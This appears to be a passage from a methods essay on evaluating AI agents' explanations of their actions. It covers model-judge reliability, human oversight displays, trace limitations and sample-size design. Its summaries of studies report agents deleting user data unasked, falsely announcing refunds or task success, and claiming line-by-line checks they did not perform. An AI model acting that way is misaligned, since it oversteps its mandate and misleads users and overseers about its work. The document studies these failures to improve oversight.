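Method A does better when all steps count equally, but method B does better whenever a consequential step counts for more than 1.5 times as much as an ordinary one, so the exact weight matters little in this case. In a closer comparison the weights could decide the result, so the researcher should choose them before reading any explanations.

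Somebody still has to decide which actions are consequential. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 coding sessions in which a real user objected to something the agent had decided by itself, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. Human reviewers confirmed that evidence of the decision was available before the objection and labelled how critical the decision was. After two rounds of review, they agreed on 93 of the 100 sessions. Eight language models, which saw only the history before the objection, scored between 0.26 and 0.52 out of 1 for identifying the decision. People should therefore assign the weights, or at least check them.

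Users object only to the consequences they notice. A passenger who believes her change is complete will not complain about the pending fare check, so the airline should also ask its own staff which steps can cause harm.

### Checking what the agent took for granted

Weights cannot account for a necessary action that the agent never took, because that action isn't in the log. Tracking requirements, as Vineis and colleagues do, can reveal some of these gaps. Each requirement involves three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent treats it as settled, whether there is internal evidence for it, and whether there is external evidence for it. The answers have eight possible combinations. The examples below all concern the requirement that the ticket allows a free change.

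| Treated as settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | The agent calls the Flex tool, and both its note and the booking record say "Flex" |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded | It calls the Flex tool, and only its note says "Flex" |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | It calls the Flex tool, and only the record says "Flex" |
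| No | No | No | Genuine gap | It holds off, and nothing says "Flex" |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | It calls the Flex tool, and nothing says "Flex" |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | It holds off, although its note says "Flex" |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | It holds off, although the record says "Flex" |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | It holds off, although both say "Flex" |

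The system flags the last four as mismatches. It doesn't flag the self-grounded airline run because "no external evidence" covers both a record that omits the fare class and one that lists it as "Saver", although the second is far more alarming. A third value for contradictory evidence would separate these cases.

Vineis and colleagues tested their system on 548 traces of agents that answered research questions. For 32 of the traces, a person filled in the structured report. An entry counted as a miss if any detail was wrong. The system reproduced 82% of the entries on average, and a single prompt to the same language model reproduced 6%.

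Human raters then compared the system's explanations with plain ones, which the same model had written directly from the trace. There were 26 pairs:

| Criterion | System's explanation better | Equal | Plain explanation better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the trace | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Complete | 18 | 7 | 1 |
| Well written | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Overall | 22 | 4 | 0 |

The preference is very consistent, but the pairs come from only 12 questions. The baseline was also weak because it used one prompt to a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The model failed to produce a plain explanation for 99 of the 548 traces even after 20 attempts, in some cases because the trace was too long. The ratings leave out these failures, which would have counted further against plain explanations. A more capable model might have handled the long traces and narrowed the gap.

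A model judge also compared the explanations in a larger set of pairs. It rated the system's explanation better overall in 206 of 416 pairs and the plain one better in one. But it rated 395 of 417 pairs as equal on completeness, whereas people had seen a difference in most of the pairs they rated.

### Checking the judge

Human judges cannot check thousands of claims, so most of this work depends on model judges. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested their model judge by checking 99 claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. For each claim, they checked whether an action in the log supported it.

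| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

They agreed on $29 + 26 = 55$ claims, or 56%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If the judge accepted 66 claims and the human coder 36, with no connection between their choices, the expected agreement would be

$$p_e = \frac{66}{99} \times \frac{36}{99} + \frac{33}{99} \times \frac{63}{99} \approx 0.455$$

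Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this, as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.556 - 0.455}{1 - 0.455} \approx 0.19$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so 0.19 is poor. The judge's errors were mostly false acceptances. It accepted 37 claims that the human coder rejected and rejected 7 that the coder accepted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the judge's estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. The 99 claims came from those that simple rules could not match to an action, so the judge might do better on easier ones.

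Such leniency can hide a large difference between two methods. This judge accepted 81% of the supported claims and 59% of the unsupported ones. Suppose that 50% of method A's claims and 90% of method B's are supported. If its error rates were the same for both methods, the judge would accept about 70% of A's claims and 79% of B's, shrinking a 40-point gap to 9 points. A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them by dividing the observed gap by $0.81 - 0.59 = 0.22$. But this also multiplies any chance variation in the gap by more than four, and the correction fails if the judge is more lenient towards one method.

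The judge that Vineis and colleagues used had this problem. Human raters gave a positive overall rating to 97% of the explanations from the researchers' own system and 22% of the plain explanations that the judge also rated, a difference of 75 percentage points. The judge's figures for the same two groups were 91% and 83%, a difference of 8 points.

The same judge detected unfaithful explanations much better when it could compare them with the system's structured report. It flagged 14 of the 16 explanations that people had considered unfaithful to the trace, but it also rejected about 20 of the 70 they had accepted. However, method B's structured report is not a fair answer key for comparing A with B, because B's explanations come from that report. A neutral key should come from the log or from a person who has read the log.

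Judges may be lenient partly because they respond to confident language. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service runs, including some in which an airline agent announced a refund that was not in the database. Agents falsely reported success in 45% of the failed airline runs. Five model judges tried to tell these false successes from real ones. The best AUROC was 0.64, which means that the judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification did not raise the best score.

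Judges were more likely to believe a task was complete when the agent's closing message sounded successful. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tasks, but only about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. All five judges are much weaker than today's best models, so newer ones may do better. Judges' tendency to trust successful-sounding messages could still skew comparisons of A and B, because an agent's own account may sound more confident than an outside model's summary.

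The most reliable remedy is to give the judge less to decide. In the file-review study, a program used the log to list the files the agent had opened. The judge received that list and the agent's report, and only had to classify the report's statements about coverage. In the airline case, a program could look up the fare class, tool calls and booking status, so the judge would only have to identify the claims in each sentence.

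A researcher should also test the judge on explanations with known errors. Mohammadi's approach of pairing each faulty run with a correct one can be adapted by taking a true explanation and changing one fact. The test set also needs many unaltered explanations to measure the judge's false-alarm rate. Mohammadi's best judge flagged none of 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be up to 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, up to 45% of its alarms could be false. A majority vote over three verdicts from the same model took more computation and brought no measurable gain.

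Even with these tests, the explanations being compared still need human labels. The researcher should hand-check a random sample of claims from each method, including both accepted and rejected claims, and report the judge's error rates separately for A and B.

### Confidence, satisfaction and accuracy

Human readers can be too trusting as well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent's standard display, which lists its steps with summaries. One participant believed a log entry saying that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although there were only two. In another task, the agent did not find a child's ticket price in six runs and estimated it instead,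 and only three of the six participants noticed.

The second study tried three shorter displays. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process had seemed reasonable. They also ranked the agent's full log last of four displays by preference, while people who ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first.

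The third study compared the standard display with a new one, which combined the full log with requirements, assumptions and links to the evidence. Each participant judged two right answers and two wrong ones with each display. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages. Confidence is on a seven-point scale.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
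| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display did not help people catch more wrong answers. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that participants had rejected with the standard display. Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

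The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard display, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubts gave some indication of which answers were wrong. The new display removed this difference. The samples are small, and the confidence interval for the increase in confidence on wrong answers only just excludes zero, but Hong and Roth's volunteers also gained much more confidence than accuracy.

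The display's check marks may have contributed. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's log even where it was wrong, so a requirement got a green check mark if the agent had falsely logged it as met. A display can therefore match the log and still repeat its mistakes. When scoring explanations, a judge should give less weight to what the agent wrote in the log than to what its tools returned.

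Satisfaction ratings have a similar weakness, because readers can only rate what they can see. The passenger who reads "The change is complete" has no reason to be dissatisfied until she gets to the airport. She can't mark the explanation down for omitting a fare check she doesn't know about. An honest explanation may get a lower rating because it contains bad news. Ratings can show whether people find an explanation clear or pleasant to use, which also matters, but they can't replace a test with known errors.

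In such a test, readers would decide whether to accept each result and state how confident they were. The researcher would then report confidence separately for correct and incorrect decisions. *HANSEL* (2026), a study of 14 people who checked web agents' answers, also treated time and effort, correctness, and users' opinions as separate questions.

### What a trace cannot establish

An execution trace shows what happened and in what order, so an explanation can score perfectly against it and still give the wrong cause. Method B's summary would pass every check against the trace even if the agent had picked the Flex tool only because it was first in the agent's list.

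The reasoning in a log does not always show why an agent acted. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that a model's activations could be used to predict whether it would call a tool before it had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the activations to reverse the decision, the model often justified the new choice in its reasoning instead of resisting it. An explanation based on that reasoning would match the log but miss the cause, which was the researchers' intervention.

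Stated reasons can also be partly right. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose repeatedly between two options that differed in several attributes. A statistical model of the earlier choices predicted new ones well, so the choices were systematic. But the attribute a model named as most important only partly matched the one that best explained its choice. A judge with a single log could not have found this mismatch, because one run does not contain enough choices for the comparison.

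A log can also show that an agent opened a file, but not that it checked the contents. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, in some runs it restated the faulty step correctly, approved the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line. In the main experiment, agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects when the relevant lines had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% when any of those lines were missing. Logs are therefore much more useful for refuting a claim to have checked something than for confirming it.

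Even showing that an explanation is false requires a complete log. Some agents delegate work to other agents, whose actions may be in separate records. Smyth and colleagues had to collect those records before they could tell which files an agent had skipped. If the airline's log omitted a fee check by a second agent, a judge would wrongly mark "I confirmed the fare" as unsupported.

The position paper *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale should earn credit as a rationale, not as an account of what drove the decision. A score sheet can apply this principle by putting causal claims in a separate column. If the log records the events a claim connects but cannot confirm that one caused the other, the claim should be scored as neither supported nor false. The researcher can test the most important claims by changing the supposed cause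 and rerunning the agent, and should report the rest as undecided. Otherwise, an explanation that gives no reasons could get a perfect score, even though the passenger had asked why.

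## How many users, tasks and runs a comparison needs

An explanation's score might be the share of test questions about the agent that a user answers correctly after reading it, so it lies between 0 and 1. For each user and task, the researcher subtracts the score for the trace summary (method B) from the score for the agent's own account (method A). The researcher wants to estimate $\delta$, the mean of this difference over all the users, tasks and runs that the result is supposed to cover, most of which are not in the study.

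### Why 500 scores from one user are not 500 observations

Suppose Ben reads explanations from methods A and B for each of 500 runs, and A scores 0.1 higher on average. Ben always asks about fees, and A happens to do best on those questions. His 500 score differences measure very precisely how much better A is for him. But Ana asks other questions and might do better with B. Adding another 500 runs with Ben would not show this, because he would still ask about fees, and the study would still have a sample of only one passenger from which to generalize.

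The same applies to tasks. If all the runs are Saver rebookings, repeating them shows only which method explains Saver rebookings better. The ranking might be different for lost luggage.

When every user works on every task (statisticians call users and tasks "crossed"), the variance of the average difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\delta) = \frac{\sigma_U^2}{n_U} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{n_T} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{n_U\,n_T\,n_R}$$

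$n_U$ is the number of users, $n_T$ the number of tasks, and $n_R$ the number of runs for each combination of user and task. $\sigma_U$ is the standard deviation across users of the difference between A and B. A user who gives everything a high score does not add to it, because the difference cancels that out. $\sigma_T$ is the corresponding standard deviation across tasks, and $\sigma_E$ covers all other variation, including chance variation between runs. Increasing $n_R$ reduces only the last term, which is usually small already because its denominator is the total number of runs.

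The formula assumes that the users and tasks are random samples from the groups the researcher cares about, and that their effects are independent and add up. It also makes two less obvious assumptions.

A passenger who learns from A that the agent wrote down the wrong fare class still knows it when she reads B about the same run. So each task needs two matched versions, such as two Saver rebookings with the same kind of mistake but different names and dates. Half of the users get A with the first version and B with the second, and the other half get B with the first and A with the second.

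The residual term also assumes that each combination of user and task has its own runs. If all users judge the same recorded run, anything peculiar to that run affects all of them, so its effect belongs in the task term. The researcher can avoid this by recording, say, five runs of each task and giving each run to a fifth of the users. The agent has to run for longer, but the users spend no extra time.

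### A worked design

Suppose the standard deviations are 0.20 for users, 0.15 for tasks and 0.30 for the residual. These figures are invented. With 20 users, 25 tasks and one run per combination, the variance is

$$\frac{0.20^2}{20} + \frac{0.15^2}{25} + \frac{0.30^2}{500} = 0.00200 + 0.00090 + 0.00018 = 0.00308$$

The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.0555. A study has 80% power for a given difference if it would produce a statistically significant result four times out of five when the true difference is that large. At the usual 5% significance level, this requires a true difference of about 2.80 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power), which is 0.155 here. Studies with few users need a slightly larger difference.

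| Users | Tasks | Runs per combination | Explanations each user reads | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 1 | 50 | 0.155 |
| 20 | 25 | 10 | 500 | 0.151 |
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 100 | 0.141 |
| 40 | 25 | 1 | 50 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.57 |

Giving each user ten times as many runs to read would take them days and barely help to detect smaller differences. Doubling the number of users helps much more. A comparison with 20 users could not detect a difference much below 0.125, even with an unlimited number of tasks. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, a paper on the design of psychological experiments, also concludes that adding people increases power more than adding trials.

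The last row has as many scores for each method as the first. A researcher who treated them as 500 independent observations would calculate a detectable difference of about 0.04, when the true figure is 0.57. The researcher could not discover this error from the data, because scores from a single user cannot show how much users differ.

The small gain from ten runs may be even smaller in practice, because some of the residual may come from lasting effects of particular combinations of user and task. For example, Ben may find A clearer only for refunds, and more runs with Ben would not remove that effect. One run per combination is not enough to separate such effects from chance, so a few combinations should have at least two.

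The number of runs matters more when results vary little between users and between tasks. If both standard deviations were 0.05, ten runs per combination would lower the smallest detectable difference from 0.056 to 0.044.

Detecting small differences takes many users and tasks. In the experiment by Hong and Roth, having any explanation raised people's accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Detecting a difference of that size, with the original standard deviations, would take about 1,400 users doing 1,000 tasks each. Most studies of A and B can therefore detect only large differences, and they should report a confidence interval with any nonsignificant result so that readers can see how large the true difference could still be.

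### Twelve engineers and two reports

A real comparison shows the same pattern. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath et al., 2026) compares two systems that read many execution traces and write a report on why an agent fails. The new system tests each suspected pattern against every trace, while the other is a coding agent that delegates parts of the analysis to sub-agents. Twelve professional engineers each got one report and 90 minutes to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. The researchers then ran each improved agent three times on 100 new tasks.

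Agents improved with the new system's report solved 57.4% of the tasks, and the others solved 43.2%. The variance between engineers was 53.3 (in squared percentage points) and the residual variance was only 8.8. Each engineer saw one kind of report, so the standard error of the difference combines two groups of six people and 18 runs:

$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{53.3}{6} + \frac{8.8}{18}\right)} \approx 4.3 \text{ points}$$

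Using thirty runs per engineer instead of three would have lowered this only to 4.2 points, whereas using twelve engineers per group would have lowered it to 3.1 points.

The difference of 14.2 points was statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.6 to 24.8. With six people per group, the study could reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.8 standard deviations or more. Small studies that find a significant difference also tend to overestimate it. In a repeat with harder tasks and eight engineers per group, the scores were 20.5% and 18.4%, and the difference was just short of significant ($p = 0.053$). Reliably detecting a difference of that size would have required about 15 engineers per group.

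Another problem is that everyone in a group received the same report, so the study compared only two reports. Manglik and colleagues acknowledge that one system may have done better by chance. More engineers would not have solved this problem. To avoid it in the airline study, each method should generate a new explanation for each user or small group of users.

The same researchers also had 12 experts rate the 23 findings in one report from each system. The averages were 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, and the raters agreed little with one another. Ratings this noisy could not have distinguished the two reports, even though the engineers' results differed considerably.

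### Judges and pilot studies

If a model judge scores the explanations, its bias toward A or B adds a term to the variance, $\sigma_J^2/n_J$, where $n_J$ is the number of judges. Adding users, tasks or runs does not reduce this term. If the bias has a standard deviation of 0.05 across judges, the detectable difference in the worked design rises from 0.155 to 0.209 with one judge, or to 0.168 with five.

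Anand (2026) measured this effect in *Ask Which, Not How Good* with nine model judges and 42 systems. On questions from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, a single judge that graded answers from 0 to 5 could not reach the usual standard of reliability, however many questions it graded. This held even when the analysis included only the six current judges, although five of those judges together reached the standard with 30 questions.

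Asking a judge to choose between two answers worked much better, and one judge was enough. But answers won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw them first, so a judge should see every pair in both orders. This part of the experiment was small, with only 11 systems in the final analysis.

Rerunning a judge can also make it look more consistent than it is. In Anand's first attempt, 99.8% of the repeated verdicts were exact copies, because the service that passed on the requests had stored the earlier replies and returned them again.

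Researchers need to know the standard deviations before choosing a design, and usually have to estimate them in a pilot study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends a small pilot that varies everything likely to vary in practice. In one of its examples, three model judges assessed whether chatbot replies were safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%.

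Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many verdicts. Increasing to five prompts and eight repetitions of every verdict would have cut it by only another 5% and taken 120 times as many verdicts as the design with one judge and one prompt. Messing treats judges as deliberately chosen rather than randomly sampled. A researcher who does the same can leave out the judge term, but the result then applies only to the judges in the study.

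Pilot estimates are rough. If eight users give an estimated standard deviation of 0.20, the true value could easily lie between about 0.13 and 0.41, so planning with a value above the estimate is safer. With a standard deviation of 0.30, the smallest difference that the design with 20 users and 25 tasks could detect rises from 0.155 to 0.209.

### Repeated runs of a benchmark

Advice on sample size for agents is often quite different, because it concerns success rates on a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times each of two agents must complete a whole benchmark to detect a difference between them with 80% power. The columns show the lowest, middle and highest standard deviations they observed between runs, in percentage points.

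| Difference to detect | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers follow from the usual formula for comparing two averages. If an agent's score varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, its average over $n$ runs has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The difference between two agents has variance $2\sigma^2/n$, so a difference of $\Delta$ is detectable if

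$$\Delta \ge 2.80\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge 2\left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With $\sigma = 1.5$ and $\Delta = 2$, this gives $2 \times 2.1^2 = 8.8$, or 9 runs per agent. Halving $\Delta$ to 1 point quadruples the result to 35.3, or 36 runs per agent. Each run covers 500 tasks, so comparing two agents then takes 36,000 executions. The entries of 1 work only if the standard deviation is already known, since it can't be estimated from a single run.

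The table treats the 500 tasks as fixed and involves no users. *New Report*, which introduces a guide to the statistics of AI evaluation from NIST, the US standards agency, calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

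Repeated runs are very effective if the airline cares only about the 20 users and 25 tasks in the worked design, because the user and task terms then disappear. The comparison could detect a difference of 0.038 with one run per combination and 0.012 with ten. But an airline that wants to choose an explanation method for all its passengers needs a result that holds beyond those users and tasks, so it cannot take its sample size from a table like this one.

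### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) summarises how much repeated scores have in common. It divides the variance between groups, $\sigma_b^2$, by the total, which also includes the variance within groups, $\sigma_w^2$:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

A group can be all the scores from one user or all the runs of one task. For the 12 engineers, the ICC was $53.3/(53.3 + 8.8) = 0.86$. With $m$ scores per person, each person contributes as much information as

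$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

independent scores. Three runs per engineer were therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones, and even a thousand would have been worth less than 1.2.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, applied the ICC to agents by grouping runs by task. They ran agents up to 64 times per question on two benchmarks, including GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools. Their calculations also support using more tasks rather than more runs per task. If results vary five times as much between tasks as between repeated runs, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs spread over 10 tasks.

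They take a high ICC as a sign that an agent is consistent, and argue that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC improves too. Their own results on GAIA's hardest questions give reason to doubt this. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it.

| | GPT-4o with search | GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6% | 44.2% |
| Variance between questions | 0.019 | 0.160 |
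| ICC | 0.304 | 0.629 |
| Variance within questions | 0.044 | 0.094 |

GPT-5's ICC was twice GPT-4o's, but its results on the same question varied about twice as much from run to run. GPT-4o's ICC was low mainly because it failed almost every question, which left little variance between questions. An agent that solved every task every time would have no variance between tasks or between runs, so its ICC would be undefined. The ICC is useful for deciding whether to add runs or tasks, but it is a poor measure of reliability by itself. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend also reporting the variance within questions.

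Estimates from few runs can also be too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, the estimated ICC fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64. The average of two runs is noisy, and the calculation behind these estimates counted this noise as differences between questions. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a version of the calculation that corrects for this.

### What to report

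A second team can check a comparison only if it knows how the first team made it. The following items matter most:

| Item | What it lets a second team repeat |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and dates | Running the same agent, for as long as the provider offers that version |
| Prompts for the agent, both explanation methods and the judge | Producing and scoring explanations in the same way |
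| Tool states, such as the starting bookings and software versions | Starting every task from the same situation |
| Full traces | Explaining and scoring the same runs again, even with new methods |
| Who the users were and how the researchers found them | Recruiting a comparable group |
| Which runs and users were excluded, and why | Redoing the analysis with and without them |
| The judge's agreement with people, separately for A and B | Checking whether its own judge makes the same errors |

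Many papers that compare systems with a model judge omit details of the evaluation. In Anand's audit of such papers, 91.2% named the judge, but only 38.8% gave its exact version and 19.8% stated whether the evaluation was repeated.

The full traces are the most valuable item to share, because they remain useful after a provider withdraws or changes the model. Researchers can also use them to answer questions that the original study did not cover, such as where two runs first diverged. An airline would have to replace passengers' names and booking references before sharing its traces, and it should keep each replacement the same throughout a run so that readers can still follow what happened. Each score should be labelled with its user, task and run so that a second team can estimate the variances and plan a larger study.

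Exclusions can change both the average and the variance. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* reports the ICC both for all runs and for only those that met a minimum standard, because selecting runs by outcome can bias the estimate.

The judge needs more than a high ICC over repeated verdicts. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling sessions, points out that this ICC describes repeated outputs of one system, not agreement among independent raters. The study therefore compared each model's scores with an expert panel's separately. The airline should publish the human-labelled explanations with their labels so that a second team can test a newer judge on them before using it to score A and B.
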